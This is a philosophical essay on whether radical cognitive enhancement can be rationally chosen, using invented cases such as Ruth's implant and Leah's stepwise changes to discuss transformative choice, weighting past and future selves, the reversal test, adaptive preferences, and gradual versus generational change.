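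Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, has values of this kind. He values seriousness in books, work and conversation, and thinks joking is a waste of time. But he would like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about fun, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that spending time with her would change him. If he spends time with her for this reason, he is following his present values, which include a view about what his values should be.

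Openness of this sort could change Ruth's decision even if her later standards get no weight. Suppose she has always hated the thought of dying with the same outlook she had at thirty, and on reflection this adds 35 points to her present score for the enhanced life. That life then scores 75 against 70 for the unenhanced one, so she should have the operation. Agar could still say that she overrates novelty, but not that she has ignored her present values.

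Blackford makes a similar point about the human values Agar appeals to. In an exchange about immortality, the philosopher Niko Kolodny asked Samuel Scheffler why people shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Blackford suspects that many already do. Even if all human beings shared certain values, these might include a wish to escape human limits rather than a wish to remain human.

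Blackford nevertheless sees a difference between radical enhancement and becoming a doctor. A medical student has met doctors and has some idea, perhaps a naive one, of which of her values will change, but nobody has met a radically enhanced person. So he uses Callard's terms to call radical enhancement an adventure, like a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", rather than an aspiration. He counts this as a reason to hesitate and to proceed in stages. The difference also limits what Ruth's openness can justify. Being open to any new standards would include being open to the pod people's, and if she is open only to some, she needs to know which ones the implant would give her.

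### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew thinks a person should take both present and later standards into account when choosing. He treats someone whose values change as a group of selves, each with its own values, and asks how the group should decide. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a blog post about his book, he says the present self holds the power to decide for a while, then passes it on. Because its decisions affect later selves, it owes their values some consideration, though it may give its own a bit more weight. It may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices now benefit it.

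Pettigrew takes a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome, but does not average the selves' beliefs. Every self wants its beliefs to be true, so the present self can take account of what the others believe and then use its own best estimate. Values have no shared aim of this kind, and a self would have grounds for complaint if the decision ignored its values.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now scores police work at 3 and conservation at 5, because conservation leaves her some room to direct herself. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would score police work at 10 and conservation at 1. As a conservation officer, she would keep her present values. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *α* and her future self the rest, police work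 scores 3*α* + 10(1 − *α*) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if *α* is below 5/7.

If *w* is the weight of Ruth's earlier standards, the same method gives the enhanced life a score of 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*), or 90 − 50*w*. The old life scores 70, because her standards won't change if she keeps it, and her present and future selves will score it the same. The enhanced life scores higher only if 90 − 50*w* is greater than 70, so *w* must be below 0.4. Ruth should therefore refuse even if she gives her two selves equal weight.

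This calculation leaves out the 20 points that the old life would get by Ruth's later standards. If she refuses the implant, she will never have those standards, so she won't become dissatisfied with the old life. If they counted anyway, the old life would score 70*w* + 20(1 − *w*), and changing would score higher whenever *w* was below 0.7. Whether Ruth should have the operation can therefore depend on whether she counts standards that she would never hold if she refused it.

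Pettigrew's appeal to what selves owe each other raises a related doubt. If Ruth accepts the implant, she may well owe something to the enhanced Ruth who will live with it. But if she refuses, there will be no enhanced Ruth to wrong. Counting the 90 points in favour of the operation is a little like having a child because the child would be happy. Some people think the child's happiness would be a reason to have the child, but the potential parents don't owe it to anyone to do so.

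The proposal also makes it possible again for the gravel surgeon's offer to win. If Ruth's present standards have a weight of 0.9 and score a life of gravel at zero, her later standards, with a weight of 0.1, need only score it above 700 for that life to beat a score of 70. A scale that stopped at 100 would rule this out. Without such a limit, the surgeon can overcome any weight below 1 for her present standards by promising a high enough score from her later ones.

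Ruth still has to choose the weight. Burri (2022) points out in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that the rational part of the theory requires only that the weights add up to one. Pettigrew argues, however, that some weights are more reasonable than others, and that selves more like the present one should usually count for more. This brings him close to Agar on radical enhancement, since the more the implant would change Ruth, the less her enhanced self's opinion would count.

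Burri finds this unsatisfactory. In her example, Fernanda must make a binding choice about a tenth of her retirement savings. She would now like to spend the money on quirky portraits, but she knows she will want to give it to charity once she retires. If she favours the self most like her present one, she will choose the portraits, yet it seems at least as reasonable to give extra weight to her later, more generous values. Pettigrew can add this consideration to his theory, but then the choice depends on the judgement that the later values are better. Ruth could use such a judgement only if she already knew which of her two sets of standards was better.

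### Putting both selves on one scale

The 0.4 threshold also assumes that a point represents the same amount of value before and after the operation. Pettigrew compares averaging two selves' scores without a common scale to calculating an average temperature for the Earth using Celsius in the north and Fahrenheit in the south. Doubling all of Ruth's later scores would not change her later preferences, but it would raise the enhanced life from 90 to 180, and changing would then score higher for any *w* below about 0.79. Halving them would lower the 90 to 45, and the operation would not be worth having at any weight.

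A standard way to obtain such numbers for one person at one time is to assign 100 to the best outcome she can think of and 0 to the worst. If she is indifferent between keeping her old life for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, her old life scores 70. The same method would work on the enhanced Ruth, but it would not show whether her best outcome is worth as much to her as the present Ruth's best outcome is to the present Ruth.

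Scoring everyone's best outcome 100 and everyone's worst 0 lets an outcome's score rise even when the person dreads it as much as ever. Pettigrew imagines a man called Michael who keeps thinking of worse things that could happen. Each new horror scores 0, so the previous one gets a higher score. The economist John Harsanyi suggested instead that a judge imagine being each of two people and compare their situations. Pettigrew doubts that this will help with changing selves, because the future selves who raise the problem are often the hardest to empathise with.

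Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard methods for comparing values between people works for one person's different selves, though he thinks a related one does. If a bad toothache and a good night's sleep were each worth exactly as much to Ruth after the operation as before, those two fixed points would be enough to line up the rest of her old and new scales. But the more an enhancement changes, the fewer fixed points it is likely to leave. Anaplian, in Banks's novel, can turn off both pain and fatigue, so a toothache or a night's sleep may not be worth the same to her as before.

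### Choosing without knowing

Pettigrew's method also requires Ruth to know what her later self would care about, not just how strongly. He shows this with a man deciding whether to adopt a girl. If adoption is described only as becoming her father, it scores 2 at every stage of his life, and not adopting scores 1. But his feelings about having an introverted or an extroverted daughter will shift as he learns which she is likely to be. When he scores those two possibilities separately, the same method gives adoption a total of 0, so he should not adopt. Pettigrew therefore proposes describing the options in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Ruth can hardly do that if enhancement will make her care about things she can't yet conceive of.

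Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, conclude that some enhancements are impossible to choose rationally. They call a choice rational if it serves the chooser's own values, regardless of whether it would be good for society. They give the example of a game show contestant who wants as much money as possible and has to pick one of two closed boxes. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, while the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud one. She knows a lot about the boxes, but nothing that helps her work out which holds more money. Similarly, a surgeon's leaflet about how fast Ruth will be able to calculate might not help her judge whether the enhancement would serve her values.

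Lyreskog and McKeown's first two premises, that a rational choice needs sufficient information and that nobody can have it before a transformative experience, are largely definitions. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the third, that some enhancements are, or produce, transformative experiences. They accept that someone can rationally decide to go swimming for the first time, because she can watch swimmers and ask them about it. But nobody has ever had an IQ of 500, and Lyreskog and McKeown compare people considering such an enhancement to people who lived before the first astronauts went into space.

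In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) thinks that such ignorance is rarer than Paul supposes. People can usually give an unfamiliar experience a rough value by comparing it with things they have done and asking others who have had it. Someone who has never had a child can still know that having one would be better than being boiled in oil. Chang makes an exception for basic kinds of ability that no human has ever used, such as travelling by thought alone. Sensing radio waves might qualify. Calculating much faster seems more like an increase in an existing ability, though Ruth would have nobody to ask about it.

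Chang also points out that what an experience feels like is only part of its value. Ruth may score the enhanced life at 40 mainly because she expects it to end her marriage. She can know that she doesn't want her marriage to end without knowing how it feels to think like a posthuman. Still, she may be wrong that the enhanced life would end it, and Lyreskog and McKeown are right that she has no evidence from people who have lived such a life.

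Even where their argument succeeds, it does not show that Ruth should refuse. If she cannot score the enhanced life at all, she cannot conclude that her old life is better, so refusing fails the same test as accepting. To justify refusing, she needs another principle, such as avoiding gambles she doesn't understand.

Some writers hope that AI could supply the missing information. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* considers a digital copy of a person that has already "become" a parent and can talk to her about it, which might make her future self seem less strange. The technology does not yet exist, and *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* argues that even an accurate forecast of great satisfaction under very different values might not justify adopting those values. Ruth already has such a forecast in the 90 points.

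Paul's own suggestion, as Chang reports it, is that someone who can't assign a value to an experience can still assign one to finding out what it is like. The person then chooses between discovering who she would become and staying as she is. Ruth might accept the operation for this reason if discovery were worth more than 30 points to her, because that would raise the enhanced life's score above 70.

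This brings back the priority of present values, because it depends on how much Ruth values discovery tonight. Discovery is also worth less to her than it usually is. A traveller who tries durian and hates it can spit it out and never buy it again. But if Ruth finds out what enhancement is like, she will judge what she learns by her later standards, so it won't lead her to use the switch even if it would have horrified her present self.

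### Keeping what one already has

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that attachment to the familiar can be reasonable, even if, as someone who favours enhancement may suspect, respect for present values is only that. In Davies's example of Cohen's view, someone could destroy a beautiful statue and use the material to make an even better one. Cohen holds that she would have some reason not to, although the world would then contain more beauty, because the existing statue deserves regard as the particular thing it is, with its own history. A large enough gain could outweigh this reason, and Cohen accepts that people will disagree about how large it must be.

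The view is most persuasive when applied to people. Hardly anyone would drop an old friend on meeting someone slightly funnier and kinder, and Davies thinks that a person who did so would not have understood friendship. Most people in couples want companionship with their particular partner, and would not look for someone who could provide it more efficiently. Davies therefore bases his version of Agar's argument on a person's own values rather than those typical of the species. He accepts that, as a result, conversion might not be so bad for someone who is emotionally closed off and would gladly lose the feelings she has left.

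Davies thinks the argument gives someone like Ruth some reason to refuse radical cognitive enhancement, even if she would soon find a relationship that suited her new mind better. But her marriage might survive, since highly intelligent people still enjoy food, sex, travel and conversation. And the worry arises only for very powerful enhancements, which also have the greatest benefits, so those benefits may outweigh it.

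He does not think it carries over to treatments that stop ageing. Agar fears that people who might live for thousands of years would become too afraid of death to leave the house. Suppose a trip to the cinema carries a one in ten million chance of a fatal accident (the figures are invented). The expected loss of life is about two minutes for someone with 40 years ahead of her, but three and a half hours for someone with 4,000. Davies replies that people do not think about risk in this way now, and there is no reason to expect them to start. People do sometimes change their habits when they learn of a danger, as they did with smoking, but usually when the harm is likely and they hear about it constantly.

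Even if Agar were right about the fear, the fear would not be the kind of change that threatens Ruth. A woman who stays at home because she has so much to lose may still love films and miss her friends. She would count her isolation as a loss by her own standards and could have good reason to give up the treatment or take more risks. Cohen's view can also favour life extension. As Blackford notes, physical and mental decline already prevents people from doing things they have long enjoyed, so someone who wants to keep what she values has a reason to resist ageing. Davies reports an argument by Pugh and two colleagues that some changes may be necessary to preserve existing value.

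### The reversal test

Cohen defends a preference for existing things, but people can also prefer the status quo by mistake. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord devised a way to look for this mistake and applied it to intelligence.

1. Someone objects that a large increase in human intelligence would make things worse.
2. Ask her whether a large decrease would also make things worse.
3. If she says yes, she is claiming that intelligence happens to be at or near its best level already, although it could have been at many others.
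4. She then has to explain why. If she cannot, there is reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is the present one.

The test doesn't prove that she is wrong. Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of explanation, including the costs of making a change and the risk that it will go badly. If a country drives on the left, the cost of moving everyone to the right may justify staying on the left. But Ruth's implant works perfectly and puts her through only one unpleasant afternoon, so she needs a different explanation.

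Agar's account of value can provide one. Ruth chose her husband, her work and her favourite books with the mind she has. A much weaker mind could not follow the books, and a much stronger one might find them dull. Both changes look worse to her because she chose things that suit her present mind. She can pass the test without valuing her present level of intelligence for its own sake, as long as she values things that depend on it.

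Anyone could give this explanation, which weakens it. The enhanced Ruth could say that her pleasures fit her new mind, and she might refuse a further enhancement on the same grounds. Each Ruth can explain why her own level is best for her, but neither explanation shows that the other's level is worse. Bostrom and Ord could reply that we should suspect bias in people who judge their current level to be the best, whatever that level is.

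Their second version of the test is designed to separate bias from a genuine objection. Suppose a chemical has got into the water supply and will slowly lower everyone's intelligence. Doctors can cancel its effect with a permanent gene therapy, and most people would want them to. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone's intelligence will then rise above its original level unless the doctors undo the therapy. Someone who thinks the doctors should not undo it has accepted a rise that she originally opposed, which suggests that she disliked change as such.

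This works well for a modest rise, since few people would pay to have their intelligence lowered by a few points. But if the doctors ask after a radical rise, people will answer by their later standards and will probably refuse to undo the therapy. According to the argument about reversal, they would refuse whether or not the rise was a mistake, so their refusal is no evidence that the original objection was biased. The doctors therefore have to ask while people still have their old minds and standards.

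If they do, the test can still reveal something about each person. A man who would undo the therapy to save his marriage is consistent, because he opposes the rise even when preventing it takes effort. Another man, who had cited his marriage as a reason to refuse enhancement, might want to leave the therapy alone. Unless he can point to some drawback of undoing it, inertia probably explains his original refusal better than love does. For either man, the test can't show whether the enhanced life would be better, because it would be better by his later standards but might not be by his present ones.

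### A right to stay the same

Ruth's employer might want an enhanced engineer, and her husband, if he has already had the operation, might want a wife who can keep up with him. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that people have a moral right to affirm who they have been by declining a transformative choice. He bases this right on self-authorship, the way people help to make themselves who they are through their own decisions over the years. He thinks they could not have values of their own without it. The right therefore doesn't depend on how good the resulting life is.

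Silver adapts the film *The Terminator*, in which Sarah Connor learns that her future son will save humanity in a war against machines. He imagines a stranger from the future demanding that she become pregnant for this purpose. Silver thinks she perhaps ought to have the child because so much is at stake, but the demand would still wrong her. In his more ordinary example, Samuel is 17 and has enough credits to skip his last year of school. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go to university early, even if he would end up happier.

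The right does not require anyone to stay the same. Silver bases his argument on one by the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who claims that people have the opposite right, to find out who they will become by making a transformative choice. Silver accepts both rights. If both exist, Ruth's husband may not pressure her into the operation, and he may not stop her from having it just because he prefers her as she is. But neither right determines whether she should have it. Silver suggests that she may owe it to herself not to change on a whim, which would give her present standards a small advantage.

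People can also lose the right to stay as they are. Silver thinks a bully may forfeit it, because his present way of living violates the rights of others. He also accepts that this right gives little protection to people who have not yet shaped their own values. That matters for Miriam, whose family wants to take her away from the sect. After years there, she would refuse to leave, and her present standards would support her refusal. But if the sect made it very hard for her to leave, it did much to make her the person she is, so her claim to remain that person is weaker than Ruth's.

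## Gradual change compared with abrupt change

Ruth's implant would change her in one afternoon. A more cautious surgeon might offer her the same result through small adjustments over ten years, with a check-up after each one. Most people would find this less frightening. Whether it is also safer, as many would assume, depends largely on who judges the results of each check-up and by which standards.

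### Danaher's question and Agar's reply

Danaher put the case for gradual change to Agar in 2014. He suspected that Agar was imagining something like uploading a whole mind to a computer, and asked why the change couldn't be slower and more partial, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. In his letter of reply, Agar agreed that an abrupt change is intuitively more frightening. But he thought a person could have good reason to resist a gradual one too, and gave dementia as his example. The thought of becoming demented overnight is terrifying, but someone who wants to avoid dementia should also try to prevent dementia that comes on slowly.

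The reply shows that reaching a bad condition slowly doesn't make it good. But growing up is slow too, so the reply doesn't show that radical enhancement is a bad condition. Dementia also differs from the changes that concern Agar, in which a person remains competent but acquires new standards and sees no reason to go back. A woman in the early stages of dementia usually still thinks it terrible to lose her memory, and would take a cure at once. Later she may be unable to judge at all.

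Agar can't dismiss speed altogether, because he relies on it in his book. He argues there that growing up is a poor model for radical enhancement, partly because children acquire their abilities gradually, through practice and effort, while enhancement would supply new ones quickly and with little effort. If that makes growing up less disruptive, an enhancement that took as long and required as much work should be less disruptive too.

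Danaher's proposal has a different weakness. Each stage of an enhancement could be strongly linked to the one before it, while the last had almost no link to the first. Similarly, along some old roads in Europe, people in each village could understand those in the next, but people from the two ends could not understand each other. This matters if Ruth cares about keeping her present attachments, because strong links between neighbouring stages don't guarantee that she will.

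### Moderate steps

Brennan starts from Agar's own approval of moderate enhancement. He imagines a society that has enhanced itself moderately and kept its values. Its enhanced abilities eventually become normal, and people can then take another moderate step. If each generation does the same, a later one will have abilities radically greater than ours, although no generation took more than a moderate step.

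A child born late in the series would need all the earlier enhancements as well as the newest one. For someone who started out unenhanced, that would add up to a radical enhancement. Brennan therefore adds three caveats:

1. Any new enhancement should have only moderate effects compared with the person's own baseline.
2. Researchers should measure that baseline when the person is at least two years old.
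3. To keep the effects moderate compared with the baseline, people must receive some enhancements before birth or early in life.

Brennan chooses the age of two because a child that young has only a basic sense of who she is and does not yet value human sport or science. On average, people also remember nothing from before their third birthday. A child enhanced in the first year of life therefore has no developed standards to replace and no remembered life to devalue. He admits that this will disappoint many supporters of radical enhancement, because they are unlikely to live long enough to benefit and the series may never reach radical enhancement.

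Blackford also thinks that radical enhancement must come through moderate enhancement, which would allow "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations". A society that had taken several steps would have some experience to draw on, which would partly make up for the lack of role models. He compares the work to building a medieval cathedral, which took more than one generation.

These positions make different assumptions about who judges the change. Agar has the unenhanced person judge the final result before she takes the first step. Danaher's proposal requires only that each stage be closely linked to the previous one. Brennan's caveats compare a person's abilities with a baseline, so researchers could apply them without asking anyone whether the change was an improvement. Blackford thinks people should choose by the values they have at the time, so each judgment would use whatever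 values the previous step left. A person could therefore approve every step if her standards shifted slightly after each one.

Blackford suggests a test that could stay the same for every group of stocktakers. He says that enhancement should not undermine the empathy and social bonds that he assumes everyone values. But if one step made people care a little less about those bonds, the next group would have a little less reason to apply the test.

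### Ten steps or one jump

An invented model shows how much depends on the judge. Let a person's possible states run from 0, which is unenhanced, to 10, which is radically enhanced. A woman called Leah starts at 0. When her standards are at point *s*, she gives state *x* a score of

3(*x* − *s*) − (*x* − *s*)²

The first part of the formula represents what she gains in ability, and the second represents how alien the state seems to her, which matters little for nearby states but a lot for distant ones. Her present state always scores 0, so she accepts a move only if it scores more than 0. Whenever she moves, her standards also move to the new state.

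From 0, a single step scores 3 − 1, or 2, so Leah takes it. A jump straight to 10 scores 30 − 100, or −70, so she refuses it. But once she is at 1, her standards are also at 1, so the step to 2 scores another 2, as does every later step. She therefore reaches 10, the state she refused to jump to, in ten steps, approving each one. She never has reason to step back, because that scores −3 − 1, or −4. Returning from 10 to 0 in one move would score −30 − 100, or −130.

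| State | Step into it, by the standards she has just before | State itself, by her original standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 6 | 2 | −18 |
| 8 | 2 | −40 |
| 10 | 2 | −70 |

Making the steps smaller would not protect her. If she moved a tenth of a point at a time, each step would score 0.29, and she would reach 10 after approving a hundred steps instead of ten.

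Suppose a doctor warns Leah that if she takes the first step, she will go all the way to 10. Her real choice is then between 0 and −70, so she should refuse the first step even though it is an improvement in itself. She should take it only if she can be sure of stopping soon afterwards.

Leah could rely on her later selves to stop if they also looked ahead. Suppose they all know that the series ends at 10 and care only about where they end up. At 8, she would go on to 10, which scores 2 by her standards there. At 7, state 10 would score 0, so she would have no reason to go on and would stay. At 4, she would know that going on would take her only to 7, which would score 0, so she would stay there too. By the same reasoning, she would stay at 1. At 0, she could therefore take one step, knowing she would then stop.

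So Leah reaches 10 only if she considers just the next step each time, or if she doesn't know where the steps lead. People starting a real series of enhancements wouldn't know where the steps lead. If they asked at each stocktake only whether the next step was an improvement, they could approve a path that they would have rejected as a whole.

Leah could instead judge every state by her original standards and refuse any that scores below her starting point. She would then stop at 3, which scores 0, because 4 scores −4. A stricter rule, allowing only moves that are improvements by her original standards, would stop her at 1, since 2 scores no higher. But at 3, Leah no longer has those standards. By her current ones, the step to 4 is a gain of 2 that the rule prevents.

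She might also be right to break a rule that holds her to her original standards. The man who lost his religious prejudice over years of working alongside people of another faith could have gone through such a series. At first he might have agreed only to share a table at lunch, and he would have been appalled to learn that he would one day be godfather to a colleague's child. A rule that held him to his original standards would have stopped him at about that point. The model explains how someone can reach a state she would once have rejected, but not whether she was right to reject it.

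### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses. He is then offered a million dollars to take a different pill, which would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity.

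Before taking any of these pills, Gandhi might decide that he can safely take no more than five. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of his original pacifism. He still doesn't want to be a murderer, but he sees no great harm in dropping to 90 per cent. If each later Gandhi accepts another 5 per cent drop, he will end up killing people.

Leah thinks each new state is better than the last, but Gandhi need not. He takes the pills for the money, and each time he minds their effect on him a little less. His change could therefore become rationally irreversible without being self-endorsing. It would probably be reversible at first. At 90 per cent he still hates violence, so he might gladly take a free antidote if someone reminded him where the pills were leading. Later he would have less and less reason to take it.

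Refusing even the first pill would protect Gandhi, but Alexander thinks it odd to turn down a million dollars to avoid such a small change. He recommends a Schelling fence, which is a commitment to stop at a Schelling point. He uses that term for an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. He has to set the limit before he starts, because once he is at 95 per cent he would rather set it at 90.

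Alexander compares the pills to playing a computer game late at night. He means to stop at midnight, but at midnight another ten minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes' sleep. It seems that way again at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. If he treats midnight as the only limit he is likely to keep, his choice becomes whether to stop then or play all night, and that frightens him into turning off the computer.

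The player's one advantage over Gandhi is that his ordinary standards return in the morning and give him reason to set a firmer limit next time.

### Improvements that never lead back

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studies series like Leah's and finds them encouraging. Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the policy also changes those preferences, von Weizsäcker says, this is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod can still be useful if one knows how its length changes.

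He assumes that preferences are adaptive, a term he uses more broadly than philosophers do when they discuss people like the factory worker who came to despise books. In his sense, a person's preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* while used to *x*, she still prefers *y* to *x* once she is used to *y*. The same must hold when she likes *y* at least as much as *x*. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Leah's preferences fit this definition because she never wants to undo a step she was willing to take.

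Von Weizsäcker also defines an improving sequence as a finite series of "baskets" of goods in which the person prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the preferences the earlier basket gave her. The sequence is circular if it returns to its first basket.

Adaptive preferences alone do not rule out circles, as he shows with an example of three baskets. His example could describe a woman who moves between a village, a city and the coast:

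| Where she is used to living | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Village | City, village, coast |
| City | Coast, city, village |
| Coast | Village, coast, city |

A woman never regrets her latest move, so her preferences are adaptive. But she moves from the village to the city, then to the coast, then back to the village, and she thinks each move is an improvement.

Von Weizsäcker needs further conditions to exclude such circles. He proves his main results first for his "class-room model", in which the basket a person consumes in one period determines her preferences in the next.

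- **From adaptive preferences to no circles.** If there are two goods, and preferences are adaptive, continuous, non-satiated and regular, then no improving sequence is circular. The same result holds for any larger number of goods under an extended regularity condition.
- **From no circles to a ranking.** Suppose that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, that no improving sequence is circular, and that what a person buys on a fixed budget eventually settles at a point that does not depend on her initial preferences. Then there is a continuous function *V* such that *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*) if and only if an improving sequence leads from *x* to *y*. It follows that her preferences are adaptive.

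Continuity means that a strict preference still holds after very small changes in the baskets or in the person's tastes. Non-satiation means that she prefers any basket with more of every good she already has. An indifference curve joins baskets that she likes equally. Regularity means that if two indifference curves from different preferences pass through the same basket, they either coincide or meet nowhere else. The extended condition adds, roughly, that if she can improve from *x* to *z* by way of *y*, she can also do so by way of some mixture of *x* and *z*.

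Von Weizsäcker (2014) says in the summary of a later article, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, that improvement sequences are free of circles "if and only if" preferences are adaptive. The three-basket example shows why this claim needs the further conditions.

He also gives a short proof for a special case in which satisfaction can be measured on one scale before and after a change, and people are never more satisfied with a basket than when they are used to it. A person's satisfaction rises when she moves to a basket she prefers, then rises further or stays the same as she gets used to it. Since her satisfaction is higher after every move, such moves can never bring her back to where she started.

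The theorems do not cover Leah's case. Non-satiation fails for her, because at 0 she thinks state 4 is worse than state 1. Her series still cannot be circular, because she accepts only moves of less than 3 points up the scale.

This result is less encouraging for reversal than it is for economics. The woman who moves to the city has no reason to go straight back to the village, but she will get there by way of the coast. Leah, by contrast, won't retrace her last step, and no series of moves that she approves of, however long, will bring her back to 0. Likewise, where von Weizsäcker's theorems apply, a person who has left a state through steps she approved of cannot return to it through steps she approves of. This is a stronger kind of rational irreversibility than Agar describes, since he does not discuss roundabout ways of returning.

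Some people have the opposite kind of preferences, which von Weizsäcker (2005) calls "anti-adaptive" in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*. They value a state less once they are in it, so a state they have left starts to look attractive again. This gives them a protection that Leah lacks, because a series of improvements can return them to where they started.

Von Weizsäcker treats a higher value of *V* as progress. In Leah's case, *V* could be the number of the state, so state 10 would count as better than state 0, although she rates state 10 at −70 before she starts. To support this use of *V*, he assumes that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, as long as they don't expect it to lead back to the start. He considers this a rather weak assumption. But Leah at 0 would reject the sequence if she could foresee where it ended.

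He could reply that people seldom know in detail how their preferences will change. In the 2005 paper he gives a related reason for comparing the present only with the recent past: the past is settled, while the future is open. This fairly describes how people often live. But not knowing where a series of changes will lead is no reason to think it will lead somewhere good.

The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, makes a similar objection using alcohol and tobacco. Adaptive preferences seem to describe both habits well, but it is much less plausible that people would choose in advance to acquire them. He also notices that von Weizsäcker's argument changes whose judgement it relies on. The claim that a jump would not be an improvement reports the individual's judgement, while the claim that the end of the series may still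 be better than the beginning seems to be an economist's.

If the economist's verdict settled the matter, it could justify forcing people to make the jump, much as a parent forces a child to learn the piano. Leah would then lose the main advantage of small steps, that she can refuse the next one. Vanberg adds that someone who just wants people to choose for themselves doesn't need a single correct ranking of the outcomes. In a later book, von Weizsäcker still defends his theory as one that respects individual freedom, so he presumably would not welcome force.

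### When small steps help

Suppose the third adjustment damages Leah's sleep, which she would mind by the standards she has at 0, at 3 or at 10. If she pauses at 3, she can discover the problem early and refuse the rest of the course, whereas after a jump to 10 she would discover it only when the damage was far greater. Blackford is clearly right to recommend stocktakes for mistakes of this kind. But suppose the third adjustment makes her lose interest in her oldest friends and stop minding that she has. If she paused at 3, she would then find nothing that she regarded as a problem.

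Small steps can also help if a person's earlier standards still influence their judgement. Suppose that at every state, a fifth of Leah's judgement comes from her original standards and the rest from her current ones. The next step up from state *n* is then worth 2 − 0.4*n*. This is 2 at the start, 0.4 at state 4 and zero at state 5, so she stops at state 5. If only a tenth of her judgement came from her original standards, she would not stop until state 10.

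But she would not turn back at 5. A fifth of her judgement comes from her original standards, so a step back from 5 scores −2, and she would want to take one only if she were beyond 10. Earlier standards can therefore be strong enough to stop a change but much too weak to reverse it. This makes pauses along the way more useful than a plan to go back at the end.

The calculation assumes that the surviving share stays the same however far she goes. If it halved with every step, the next step would never be worth less than 1 and she would never stop. So a slow pace protects Leah only if it helps her keep her earlier standards. With more time, she might talk things over and remember what she used to care about, but she might also forget it.

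Other people can also help. Relatives who visit a grandmother once a year may notice a decline that the daughter who lives with her has missed. Leah's husband could similarly notice the change in her if he stayed at state 0. When she reached state 5, he might tell her that she no longer listens when he talks, and she could check whether this was true. But if he and all their friends made the same adjustments at the same pace, they would all seem normal to one another.

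### When small steps hurt

A jump to 10 alarms Leah, and her alarm protects her earlier standards. Someone who offers her the jump has to show her the whole change, so she can ask herself whether she wants to become the person she would be at 10. If she considers only one step at a time, she may never ask. So anyone who wanted her at 10 for his own reasons would do better to lead her there in steps. The sect might have recruited Miriam like this, inviting her first to supper, then to a weekend in the country, and asking her to leave university only much later. If the recruiters had described her future life at that first supper, she might have walked out.

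Gradual change can also make it harder to identify a mistake. If Leah had jumped to 10 and her marriage had ended a month later, she would almost certainly have seen the connection. After ten years of small adjustments, she might blame the breakup on age or on her husband's temper. She would then not know that her changed standards had contributed to it, which could matter to her even by those new standards.

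Small steps are safer than a jump when the likely mistakes would count as mistakes by both the earlier and the later standards, or when something unaffected by the latest step still represents the earlier standards. They are more dangerous when the person's main protection was her horror at the result. Radical enhancement could involve both dangers. The risk of a failed operation is a reason to go slowly, but going slowly might also lead someone to accept a change in her values that she would have refused if she had seen all of it at once.

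### Change between generations

Brennan's plan would not require anyone older than two to change very much. Suppose the first generation stays at 0 on Leah's scale and raises its children at 1, they raise theirs at 2, and so on until the tenth generation of descendants is at 10. A woman in that generation has always had her current standards, so she has not made a rationally irreversible change. Moving her to 0 would be a new change, which she would score at −130.

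Agar accepts much of this, including Danaher's point that children born posthuman would not face a break with their past. He defends only the right of human parents to prefer human children. Some people might not mind if their children found them contemptibly primitive, but others would see this as an obstacle to a worthwhile relationship. He mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which human parents fail to relate to children whose minds are far beyond their own. He would make an exception if having posthuman children were the only way to avoid an apocalypse.

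If each generation took only one step, few parents would face such an obstacle. By the first generation's standards, its children score 2, its grandchildren 2 and its great-grandchildren 0. It would first disapprove of its great-great-grandchildren, whom hardly any of its members would live to meet. Every generation could get on well with the people it knew, even though the first would have given the tenth a score of −70 and rejected it.

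Agar's main argument is much weaker when the change happens over many generations, because it concerns a person's own good. Ruth has reason to refuse the implant because she would lose her marriage and much else that she loves. If her distant descendants find Jane Austen dull, Ruth loses nothing in her lifetime, nor do they lose anything they ever had.

She might still care. People plant oaks they will never see fully grown, and someone who loves Austen's novels may hope people will still be reading them in three hundred years. But this hope is a much weaker reason to control her descendants than her marriage is to refuse an operation on herself. Blackford says he does not oppose removing many human limits over relatively few generations, and he does not regard this as the end of humanity.

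A reviewer of Agar's book points out that what people can now do with computers would have looked like a radical increase in human intellectual powers to someone at the end of the eighteenth century. The reviewer doubts that a critic at that time would have been justified in condemning it. The comparison is imperfect, because a computer is a tool people can put down. But some standards have probably changed along with the tools. A clerk in 1800 might have been proud of adding long columns of figures in his head, and few office workers today would consider that a worthwhile career. No clerk lived through the whole change, and it is hard to say who was wronged by it.

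Under Brennan's third caveat, the enhancement would happen before birth, which avoids transforming an adult but gives the person no say. Parents already choose standards for children who cannot consent, but a child can later question what her parents taught her. An enhancement before birth might be harder to question if it shaped the abilities and interests she would use to question it.

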